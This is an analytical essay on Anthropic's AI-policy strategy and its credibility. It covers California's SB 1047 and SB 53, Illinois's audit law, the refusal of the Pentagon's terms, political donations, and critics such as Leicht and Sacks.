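Joshua Achiam's protest drew attention partly because he worked for the company he was criticizing. Anthropic's leaders similarly argue that a lab can win better AI laws by building and selling frontier models than by issuing warnings from outside. The journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) described this in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* as a belief that "leading on AI gets you a seat at the table in Washington".

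Dario Amodei defended the approach in early December 2026, in a long reply on X to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute on law and AI. Bullock had argued that Anthropic's conduct on legislation did not match its stated positions. Amodei went through several years of bills and argued that the company had always pushed for the strongest law it thought could pass. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), reproduces the whole reply in translation.

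### From revenue to legislation

The argument has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven. Sales of Claude pay for the computing power that frontier models need. By training and releasing those models, Anthropic learns which dangers are real and which safeguards are practical, and lawmakers consult it because they need that knowledge. The company also adopts safety practices voluntarily and keeps growing, so its rivals cannot plausibly claim that a law requiring those practices would ruin them. To win over part of the industry, it then accepts a weaker bill than it would like. Once a modest law is in force, stronger ones become easier to pass.

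There is good evidence that companies learn things relevant to legislation by building models. When Anthropic (2024) commented on a California bill that July, it reported that applying its Responsible Scaling Policy to a product launch had uncovered many ambiguities. It also pointed out that training a frontier model can take months, so a developer cannot fully describe every later test before training starts, and that one clause might stop outsiders from testing a model that nobody had tested yet. A careful lawyer could have found the last problem, but probably not the first two.

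Lawmakers use what the labs learn. When Illinois adopted an AI law in July 2026, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, argued that the risks were real and alluded to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability. Although a nonprofit could have predicted such a model, it could not have produced one as evidence.

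There is also some evidence that a lab can show a rule is workable by already doing what it requires. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Amodei told the public broadcaster in September 2025 that Anthropic already tested its models for catastrophic risks while being profitable and growing fast, so other large companies could do the same. The bill's author, in a California State Senate press release, described it as writing the labs' voluntary commitments into law. He named Meta, Google and OpenAI alongside Anthropic, so several companies share the credit for the example, though Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind.

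It is less clear that outsiders lack access to lawmakers. The Secure AI Project, a small nonprofit that trains no frontier models, co-sponsored the 2025 California bill and helped shape the Illinois one, which lawmakers amended at its request as well as Anthropic's. This would seriously weaken Amodei's argument if only knowledge and access mattered, but Anthropic can also divide the industry by supporting a bill that other AI companies oppose, which a nonprofit cannot do. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether Anthropic's support and compromises get laws passed that would otherwise fail.

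### SB 1047

The first big test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write safety and security protocols and test them well enough to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance, and the state could have sued for large penalties before anyone was hurt.

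Amodei wrote to Bullock that Anthropic liked many of the ideas in the bill but soon concluded that the large AI companies hated it far more than they usually hate legislation, and that it would almost certainly fail unless at least one of them was neutral or supportive. (Anthropic, with about 500 staff, did not count as large.) He was fairly sure that the original version never had any chance of becoming law, despite what its supporters on social media believed.

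So he looked for a compromise. By his account, he spent hours a day for several weeks rereading the bill, asking other companies what worried them, and studying how similar laws had worked in other industries. He also read economic theory on regulatory capture, and decided that capture was real in some industries but that critics who cited it against AI regulation made almost no sense. He then drafted several alternative designs for the bill, discussed them with its authors, and wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments.

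In that letter, which its state policy lead signed on July 23, Anthropic said it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". It wanted the legislature to eliminate the Frontier Model Division and let each developer decide what its safety protocol contained. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a developer failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a poor protocol would make the developer more likely to be liable. Anthropic called this a deterrence model and argued that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety for the state to prescribe methods. It promised to support the bill only if the legislature adopted every amendment.

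The bill's supporters thought the same requests would weaken enforcement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* summarized the main request as removing civil penalties unless a violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. It also cited polling in which 82% of California voters supported the bill's core provisions and 66% did not trust technology companies to prioritize AI safety on their own. The center's political arm had co-sponsored the bill. Voters' approval of a short description is also weak evidence of what a governor will sign. Still, the supporters had some reason to think the original bill was viable, because the state Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1.

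On August 15 an Assembly committee approved the bill with major amendments. Six days later, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter that the result was about halfway between its own version and the original. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and reduced the state's power to sue before harm occurred, but they kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and broad protections for whistleblowers. Amodei, who signed the letter, wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. He thought a company like his could manage the compliance burden.

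Amodei now describes this as a letter of cautious support, which is fair if the emphasis is on "cautious", because he listed arguments on both sides and never asked Newsom to sign. He also blamed the bill's proponents for much of the opposition, because he thought they had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late. He says he later called the governor to restate Anthropic's position, but only the two of them know how strongly he put it.

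Newsom vetoed the bill in September, which supports Amodei's judgment of the original, since a governor who rejected the softer version is unlikely to have signed the stricter one. Newsom officially objected that the bill covered only the largest models, but wanting a broader bill can't have been his whole reason, because a year later he signed a law that also covered only the largest developers.

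The veto counts against Amodei's method too. He had hoped that concessions would soften the industry's opposition, and he believes this almost worked, but by his own account the other companies decided that the amended bill was still too strict. The concessions didn't win over other opponents either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, still asked for a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), written the day after Amodei's letter. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the added flexibility but still saw "substantial problems". The bill failed even with some support from AI companies, since Elon Musk, who owned the lab xAI, had endorsed it that August. The compromise didn't save the bill, though nobody can show that an early and unqualified endorsement from Anthropic would have.

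Amodei also told Bullock that safety advocates had pushed too strong a bill and made it too partisan on social media. His impression was that this unintentionally helped create a long-lived, polarized coalition against regulation, which shaped the politics of 2025 and 2026. He complained that one investor had made a mafia-style threat to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright, while many in the safety community had attacked the company without understanding the bill's real political position.

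The timing fits, and fear of the bill could well have led so many companies to organize. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* counted 165 companies and organizations that had registered their opposition. But the industry also fought the much milder bill that followed, which suggests that many of these companies would have resisted almost any rule. The failed bill also helped its supporters. After his veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to design a framework for regulating frontier models, and Wiener built his next bill on their work (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The advocates may therefore have helped make the first law possible, even if they also created the coalition against regulation.

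### SB 53 and the states that followed

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, mostly required disclosure. The largest developers would have to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect certain whistleblowers. The July 2025 version also required outside assessments of those plans. In the last weeks of the session, legislators removed that requirement, cut the maximum fine for a catastrophe from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also changed the bill so that companies had to report the theft of a model only if someone was hurt or killed.

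On September 8, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. The Assembly passed the bill four days later by 59 votes to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29. Wiener praised the company, telling KQED that it was often hard to predict where AI companies would stand on safety, but "never Anthropic."

Critics later told Amodei that he had backed a diluted law. He replied to Bullock that Anthropic had earlier prepared a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to SB 53. He said Wiener had to compromise so that at least one large AI company besides Anthropic would be neutral. The public record neither confirms nor refutes this. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic gave technical assistance and that Wiener also talked with TechNet, a technology trade group. Wiener's office declined to tell the paper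 who was behind the individual edits.

In July 2024, Anthropic asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, for contractors to be left out of the whistleblower rules, and for developers to be able to choose what went into their own plans. SB 53 does all three. The law ended up close to what the most safety-minded lab had called reasonable, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic wrote those provisions, since other companies wanted similar things. Someone who trusts Anthropic will see this as useful expertise, while someone like LeCun will see a company helping to write its own rules.

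SB 53 also lacks the stronger incentives that Anthropic had called essential. In the August 2024 letter, Amodei warned that if a law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak safety practices and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". He also wanted harder incentives, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 fines companies for breaking its rules but creates no such liability. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that the company had concluded transparency was the right approach at that stage. His reply to Bullock, that SB 53 was a start and the most that could pass, is more convincing.

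It is hard to argue that SB 53 would have failed without Anthropic's endorsement, which came in the final week, after the main concessions, when the bill already had a good chance. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that Wiener had taken his ideas directly from the report Newsom commissioned and had dropped the most controversial part of SB 1047. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on his own experts' advice. Anthropic's support probably made signing easier by showing that a large AI company could accept the law.

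An Illinois law, SB 315, is better evidence for Amodei's view. Signed by Governor JB Pritzker on July 6, 2026, it requires large developers to hire outside auditors every year, the first such rule in the country. Developers must also report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in imminent danger. In 2024 Anthropic argued that a 72-hour deadline would distract people responding to the incident. Two years later it supported a law with that deadline, and its representatives attended the signing.

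The vote was also one-sided: 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, as Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reported. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported this one. One of its policy staff told an Illinois committee that the state could join California and New York in setting a de facto national direction. This is what Amodei's theory predicts: companies that fought the first state law preferred later ones to match it. TechNet and other trade groups still opposed the audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) credits Illinois with holding firm against a fierce lobby that lacked its two best-known AI labs, after negotiators in New York had removed a similar requirement. (Dougherty reports that New York kept a single audit, for companies that newly qualify under its law.)

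Amodei told Bullock that Anthropic played a key part in the Illinois law, which he called the strongest in the country. Reporters confirm that the company took part but can't measure its influence. According to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, lawmakers amended the bill after requests from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency. The changes clarified who could conduct audits and how to protect trade secrets. They also delayed the requirements from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the bill created no civil liability. Some changes made the law more workable, while others only made it easier on the companies. Reporters don't specify who requested which change.

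An auditor checks only whether a developer follows its own published framework, not whether the framework is any good. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything it had promised and still release something dangerous. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did with version 3.0 of its scaling policy.

Amodei also said that SB 53 had allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He gave no details, but independent evidence supports his claim about Massachusetts. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal there that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, and that has put Anthropic at odds with other big technology firms. Anthropic would have to meet that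 requirement too, so its position is better evidence of sincerity than its support for SB 53, which largely required what Anthropic already did.

In his June essay, Amodei went further and asked for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, with a government power to block their release. The timing, at least, was consistent with what he had told Newsom in August 2024, less than two years earlier, when he said that firmer rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the field knew what worked. Critics might still object that his company supported strict regulation only after it had helped to weaken SB 1047.

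### What lobbying in private leaves unproven

Much of this account comes from Amodei himself. He wrote that for every newspaper article he published, he did many similar things in private that took as much time. He said that in 2025 and 2026 Anthropic spent most of its effort on defense, especially against federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, and that it funded political groups to oppose the industry's own. The best-known attempt at preemption failed in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Amodei had publicly criticized the ban, but so had many governors and state attorneys general, and no one can determine how much one company contributed to such a lopsided vote.

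Lobbying often has to be private, because legislators bargain more freely when nobody is quoting them. But work that people cannot see gives them no reason to trust the organization doing it. When some of Anthropic's private work became public in October 2026, it hurt the company. Hashim interpreted a leaked draft of a federal AI bill as business interests winning out over safety concerns, while Amodei attributed the draft's faults to mistakes in execution. Six weeks later, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine *National Review*, that Amodei's public federal proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". So far, the company's influence has produced much more in state capitals than in Washington.

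Amodei also asked Bullock not to dismiss Anthropic's views as corporate interest, because its experience training and releasing models gives it unusual insight into how a bill would work in practice. His example was a government agency's power to block a model. He argued that an agency that has to justify its decisions to a court tends to be more rigorous than one with unlimited discretion, which sounds strict but can become lax because it never has to explain itself.

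This may be true, but he chose a poor example. Running a frontier lab gives nobody special insight into whether courts make agencies more careful. That is a question about administrative law, and a lawyer at LawAI is better placed to answer it. Anthropic's advice deserves extra weight on how long a test takes or what an incident looks like from inside a lab, but its views on how to design a government agency should get the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

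### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 Anthropic had a chance to show publicly that it would accept losses for its principles. It had a US Defense Department contract worth about $200 million, and Claude was the only AI model running on the Pentagon's classified networks. The department demanded that Anthropic remove policy safeguards on Claude. Amodei objected to Claude's possible use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In a statement on February 26, he accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

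The $200 million contract was a small loss, less than 2 percent of the $14 billion in revenue that PRNEWS's *Anthropic Walked the Walk* reports for the company. The government's reaction was a bigger threat. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which endangered its business with military contractors. A federal judge in California suspended these measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said preserved similar limits.

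Gregg Feistman, a professor of public relations who wrote the PRNEWS article, thought the refusal showed a company living by its values and would earn it trust. He allowed that a cynic might see an attempt to cast Anthropic as the good AI company and its rivals as the bad ones, but he saw no evidence so far that Amodei didn't mean what he said. Zvi gave the company credit too. The administration, however, treated the company as an unreliable supplier.

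Anthropic took a popular position, so the cynic has a point. In a Morning Consult poll that Feistman cites, 70% of Americans said that using AI to monitor citizens without a court order violated the Constitution, and only 21% supported developing and deploying weapons controlled by AI. Within days of the refusal, Claude was the top free app on Apple's US chart. An insincere company might have accepted the loss of one contract for that much goodwill. It would have been much less likely to risk being shut out of the whole federal market, and Amodei could not have known that courts or customers would limit the damage.

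The refusal is therefore fairly strong evidence that Anthropic will accept a serious loss to keep limits on how a government uses its models. It is weaker evidence about the promises critics worry about most. After refusing a customer's terms, Anthropic could still train its next model and sell it to everyone else, whereas pausing development would threaten its position at the frontier. Someone who trusts the company on surveillance because of the refusal would still have little basis for predicting whether it would pause if its own safety tests showed that it should.

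The dispute also complicates the argument that commercial standing earns influence. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon only because it had built something the Pentagon wanted, and no nonprofit could have done the same. But refusing damaged its relations with the administration whose cooperation it needs for federal rules. Amodei told Bullock that parts of the government had been considerably hostile to the company, and he attributed this partly to its fight for regulation. A lab can take such a stand only by risking the access it built its business to gain, and it may lose that access if it takes many.

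### Whether safety-minded people should stay

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most influential researchers in AI, rejected this approach in October 2026, when he advised people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. His career gives the advice some force, because he reaches governments without selling a frontier model. He has chaired an international scientific report on AI safety and founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer kinds of AI. But few employees of the frontier companies could expect to be heard as he is. Bengio also has an interest in the matter, since LawZero recruits from the same small pool of researchers as those companies.

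Staff who stay at Anthropic can point to things they have changed, as Karnofsky does in his account of making Claude harder to jailbreak. They also supply the knowledge that Anthropic's advice to lawmakers depends on. If they all left, the company would keep its commercial standing, and perhaps its access to lawmakers, but fewer people inside would use that access to argue for safety.

Safety staff help an AI company recruit and reassure outsiders, whether or not they win arguments inside. An employee who resigns stops giving the company that help and can become more believable, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he left OpenAI. But someone can resign only once, and lawmakers may lose interest as a former employee's knowledge goes out of date. For an employee deciding whether to take Bengio's advice, the most useful evidence is how often safety staff have changed the company's decisions when doing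 so cost it money, which outsiders mostly can't see.

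## The view that policy campaigning costs a lab its credibility

Lawmakers consult Anthropic because the company sees what its models can do before outsiders do. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks the company weakens that advantage whenever it campaigns. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, published in late 2025, he argued that a frontier lab can be a neutral authority on AI's effects, an advocate for particular laws, or a political renegade that keeps its distance from the party in power, but no longer all three.

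Leicht cares most about a lab's role as a neutral authority. Many safety advocates expect governments to act only after a warning shot, a small disaster or near miss that reveals a larger danger. Somebody has to recognize the event, trace it to AI and explain how much worse it could have been, which is difficult after a cyberattack or a disease outbreak. A lab has the usage records, and it normally has a commercial reason not to raise false alarms about its own product. Leicht expects labs to keep more of their strongest models for internal use, where nobody outside the lab could warn of a problem.

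He also sees some value in the other roles. Legislators treat Anthropic's support as a sign that a bill can't be too hard on the industry. He thinks the company's coolness toward the Trump administration is mainly a matter of principle, though he notes that it might help the company under a later president. But a legislator who has seen Anthropic campaign for a law or quarrel with the White House will remember that when judging the company's next finding.

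### How the discount grows

Suppose a lab runs ten tests for dangerous abilities and two give alarming results. A lab that wants a law might publish only those two, and its report could still be accurate. A legislator who cannot see the other eight results has to guess what the lab left out, and the more the lab seems to want the law, the more the legislator will assume it is hiding. So the legislator discounts the findings without accusing anyone of lying.

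Leicht then argues that a lab is tempted to respond to people discounting its evidence by publishing something more alarming. This convinces skeptics that they were right about its motives, and they discount the new finding further. In Leicht's view, it hardly matters whether the lab exaggerates, because its opponents can accuse it of exaggerating either way and the impression is hard to dispel.

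Three events in the autumn of 2025 prompted his essay. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. Jack Clark, one of its founders, then described a longer-term plan to make frontier systems more transparent and use the information disclosed to argue for further policy. Finally, the company published its report on the espionage campaign that hackers had run through Claude Code, its programming tool.

Leicht thought critics made too much of Clark's remarks. Anyone who believes a technology is dangerous will expect more information about it to strengthen the case for rules, and that expectation doesn't imply a plot. Amodei later made a similar point in his June 2026 essay, writing that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had backed measures such as transparency laws partly to "tee up a fast reaction in the future". But a legislator who had taken SB 53 for a modest disclosure rule could now see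 it as the first stage of something larger. Leicht advised that a company whose endorsement is supposed to represent its industry's views should not announce a strategy so far ahead of that industry.

The espionage report is the best test of Leicht's argument, because it concerned an actual attack and many people disbelieved it anyway. LeCun's charge of regulatory capture is the kind of discounting Leicht describes, but security professionals had a different complaint. One consultant, quoted by The Stack, said the report "didn't give defenders a single IOC", or indicator of compromise, which is a technical trace that other organizations can search for on their own networks. He would presumably have said the same to a company that had never lobbied. Anthropic could have answered him by publishing the traces, but that would not have resolved LeCun's suspicion about its motives.

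There is less evidence that disbelief drives Anthropic to publish scarier findings. Leicht gives no example of a finding that Anthropic inflated for this reason. In August 2025, before it endorsed SB 53 and before the autumn's attacks on its credibility, the company reported that a criminal had used its models to steal personal data and extort the victims. It was already publishing alarming reports about its own product, so the November report can be explained without a spiral.

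### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's reply

The most prominent attack came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI. In a Berkeley talk reprinted in Import AI's *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Clark had compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds that the creatures are real. Sacks responded on October 14, 2025, that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025).

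According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He said harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He also said he preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, and had opposed only one provision of the president's budget bill, the ban on state AI laws. He added that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control.

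The exemption is a good answer to the charge about startups, since a company that wanted to burden its smallest rivals would hardly exempt them. It doesn't answer LeCun's worry about freely downloadable models, some of which come from very large companies. Anthropic also can't prove that it gains nothing from rules it already follows. Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that people like Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides had a real philosophical disagreement about the technology. He may well be right, but a sincere company can also profit from the law it wants, and that profit is enough to make an opponent's accusation plausible.

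Congress continued to ask Anthropic for testimony. On December 2, the company's head of national security testified to a Senate subcommittee about competition with China, and in his statement he thanked the Republican chairman for the invitation (Chhabra, 2025, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). China was a favorable subject for Anthropic, however, because several Republican senators shared its support for limits on chip exports.

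In August 2026 Sacks repeated the charge and warned against "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driving licenses. Kahn (2026) describes the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Gavin Baker, an investor, had blamed Amodei's warnings for turning the public against AI. Amodei replied that the public's hostility was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. If he is right, a lab that stopped campaigning would do little to improve its standing with the public. But this does not address Leicht's concern, which was about skeptical officials.

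### Political money

Leicht predicted that Anthropic might fund Public First, a political network that supports AI safeguards, and that the politics would get uglier if opponents could portray the company as "bankrolling the decelerationists". On February 12, 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reported that the group was tied to two super PACs, one for each party. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

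They faced a much richer opponent. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by billionaires, planned to spend $125 million that year to elect allies who wanted lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic (2026) explained that "we don't want to sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. It said that vast resources had gone to groups opposing safeguards, while few organized efforts supported them. It also cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. It denied that the policies were for its own benefit, saying they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself.

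In July it gave another $20 million. By then it was saying that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election. That restriction matters legally, but people following the news could easily have missed it, because Bloomberg's February headline had said the money was going to candidates. A gift reserved for public education can also free other donors' money for campaigns. Only four months before the first gift, Amodei had written that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics".

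Leicht had advised Anthropic to make sure that no such group depended too heavily on one lab. He even suggested copying Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had given to a super PAC in a way that left his company some deniability. Anthropic gave in its own name, which is more honest but easier to attack. Its share of the money was large but not overwhelming. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of that, and still less than two fifths after its second gift. The other donations also weaken one of Anthropic's reasons for giving again, because by July it could no longer say that hardly anyone else was paying for this work.

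The gifts had no obvious effect on how people received Anthropic's research. The company's next big warning came in April, when it withheld Mythos from the public. LeCun, who had left Meta, called the episode "BS from self-delusion", according to Telecomlive's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was responding to a security company's claim that smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. This charge was, if anything, milder than the one he made in November, before Anthropic had given any money, when he accused it of scheming.

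Organizations that could try Mythos for themselves reacted differently. At a Microsoft meeting, an engineer asked whether the model had lived up to Anthropic's hype, and a manager said yes, according to a recording that ProPublica described in an article on Techdirt. Microsoft was testing the model on its own code, so it hardly needed to trust Anthropic. A senator's office cannot run that test, and nobody seems to have compared what such offices thought of the company's research before and after February. Even a careful comparison might not isolate the effect of the gifts, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms two weeks after the first one, and that refusal could also explain any cooling among Republicans.

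### Experiments on scientists and journals

Researchers have run controlled experiments on the similar question of whether scientists lose credibility when they take sides. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published the best-known one in 2017. They showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post promoting an interview with him. In the mildest, he described a recent finding. In others, he discussed risks, weighed several policies or called for action in general. In the two strongest, he urged the country to adopt a specific policy, which was limiting carbon dioxide from coal plants in one and building more nuclear plants in the other.

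Wilson lost credibility only when he endorsed nuclear power, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017). His call for limits on coal plants was just as specific and did not hurt his credibility, so the policy he advocated seems to have mattered more than the act of advocating. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that they had not tested any openly partisan statements, and that participants had rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. Eos noted that people might have reacted differently to an institution.

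*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how taking a partisan position affects trust in an institution. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans and showed a random half of them a summary of the endorsement, while the others read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust rose by only 0.11 on the first measure and did not change significantly on the second. The endorsement had no detectable effect on either group's opinion of the candidates.

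Trump supporters acted on their distrust when Zhang offered participants a choice of sources for articles about how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants. Those who had not seen the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article 37% of the time, compared with about 23% for those who had. Seeing the endorsement also lowered their trust in American scientists in general, though by much less. In *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) confirmed the damage to the journal but found weaker evidence of damage to scientists as a group. Zhang measured everything in one sitting, so nobody knows how long the distrust lasted.

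Newer studies suggest that the effects between these extremes are small. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch respondents a scientist's text about replacing garden tiles with plants. Respondents found the scientist slightly more credible when he urged readers to do it than when he gave only the facts. But Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, found that Americans thought a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians slightly less competent than one who only explained research to the public, though the first scientist was no less persuasive.

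Anthropic's campaigning falls between Wilson's posts and *Nature*'s endorsement. A call for transparency laws resembles the posts, and the public broadly favors regulation. A large gift to a group with its own super PACs is closer to an endorsement, although this group works with both parties. Neither Wilson nor *Nature* stood to make money from the policies in question, so a company probably loses more credibility for the same behavior. If officials react as Zhang's participants did, Anthropic would gain little trust among Democrats such as Chris Murphy, who already believed it, and lose a lot among the Republicans it most needs to convince.

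One of Zhang's results is less discouraging for the company. Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who had felt sure of one. Anthropic has campaigned openly for years, so its next endorsement will surprise few people in Washington. It has probably already lost much of the trust that campaigning puts at risk, and going quiet would not win that trust back.

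### The cost of keeping quiet

Leicht concedes a version of this. He writes that over the next few years a lab would gain very little by turning neutral, because "no one believes you anyways", so it might as well campaign. He recommends neutrality only because he expects the argument over AI to last long enough for memories to fade. Anthropic expects AI to transform society within a very few years. If that forecast is correct, the company would earn a reputation for neutrality only after the most important laws had passed or failed, so it is right to use what credibility it has now.

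Silence also damages credibility with people who know what a lab believes. A LessWrong commenter complained that Clark, answering an open-ended question, had not mentioned the danger of AI systems acting against their makers' intentions. The commenter concluded that Clark either did not care much about this danger or was not being candid with policymakers. An observer has good reason to doubt the sincerity of a company that says its technology could cause a catastrophe but makes no effort to get it regulated. Leicht agrees that someone who saw both the promise and the danger of AI would behave much as Anthropic does.

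A company seeking regulatory capture could run a superficially similar campaign, so campaigning alone cannot settle whether Anthropic is sincere. The content of the campaign is better evidence. In announcing its second gift, Anthropic (2026) said that transparency was no longer enough, asked for fines for unsafe practices, and backed Amodei's June proposal for a power to block releases, including Anthropic's own. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would take a considerable risk by asking for that power. But Anthropic also used its findings about Mythos in the announcement to argue for both the policy and the gift, which is the combination of evidence and campaigning that Leicht warned about.

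Leicht would rather have Anthropic supply the facts and leave more of the campaigning to others. Doing so has become easier now that Public First Action gets most of its money from other donors. This approach would work less well for state bills that need a large AI company's endorsement, though Leicht doubts that such endorsements still matter much. He thought SB 53 would probably have passed anyway, and he expected future AI laws to pass as one side's victory rather than as a compromise. The lopsided vote for the Illinois law, which Anthropic and OpenAI both supported, counts against his view.

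## The view that outside checks should replace trust

Leicht wants lawmakers to be able to rely on what a lab tells them, but other critics think lawmakers should never have to. They say an arrangement is faulty if the public's safety depends on believing a company with billions of dollars at stake, however honest the company is. Governments examine all large banks, whatever their chief executives' reputations, and an honest bank loses little by it. These critics therefore care less about whether Anthropic broke its word over its scaling policy than about who can inspect the company and what happens if an inspector finds something wrong.

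### Policy work as lobbying

One argument for this view, which circulated among effective altruists in 2024, is that frontier labs depend on backers who expect a return. Training a frontier model costs so much that only large technology companies and investors can pay for it. If a lab holds back for reasons of conscience, they can move their money and computing power to one that doesn't. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and his staff, and he was back in charge within days. On this argument, a lab that wants to stay at the frontier has to behave like a profit-maximizing company, whatever its founders believe.

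A lab therefore won't keep paying for a policy department whose proposals would cost it a lot of money, even if everyone involved acts in good faith. Executives can veto such proposals or cut the department's budget, and employees who own shares learn not to write them. In other industries, people call this work corporate lobbying and are skeptical of it for that reason. AI labs have largely avoided this skepticism because their policy teams recruit from safety nonprofits, stay close to the people there, and publish what looks like impartial research on how to govern AI. The argument doesn't apply to technical safety research, since a more reliable model is usually also a better product.

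Proponents of this view predicted that labs would drop their scaling policies once these became inconvenient, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy fits that prediction fairly well. The company's support for the Massachusetts proposal, and for letting the government block Anthropic's own models, fits less well. A defender of the view could reply that Anthropic expects such rules to hurt its rivals more, but the same could be said of any law a lab supported, so the reply explains nothing about these two measures.

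The advice is sounder than the theory because a legislator can follow it without determining anyone's motives. For example, a legislator reading Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 could have checked its technical claims with another lab or an academic, and given little weight to Anthropic's request to drop the new agency until someone with nothing to gain agreed.

### Well-placed trust

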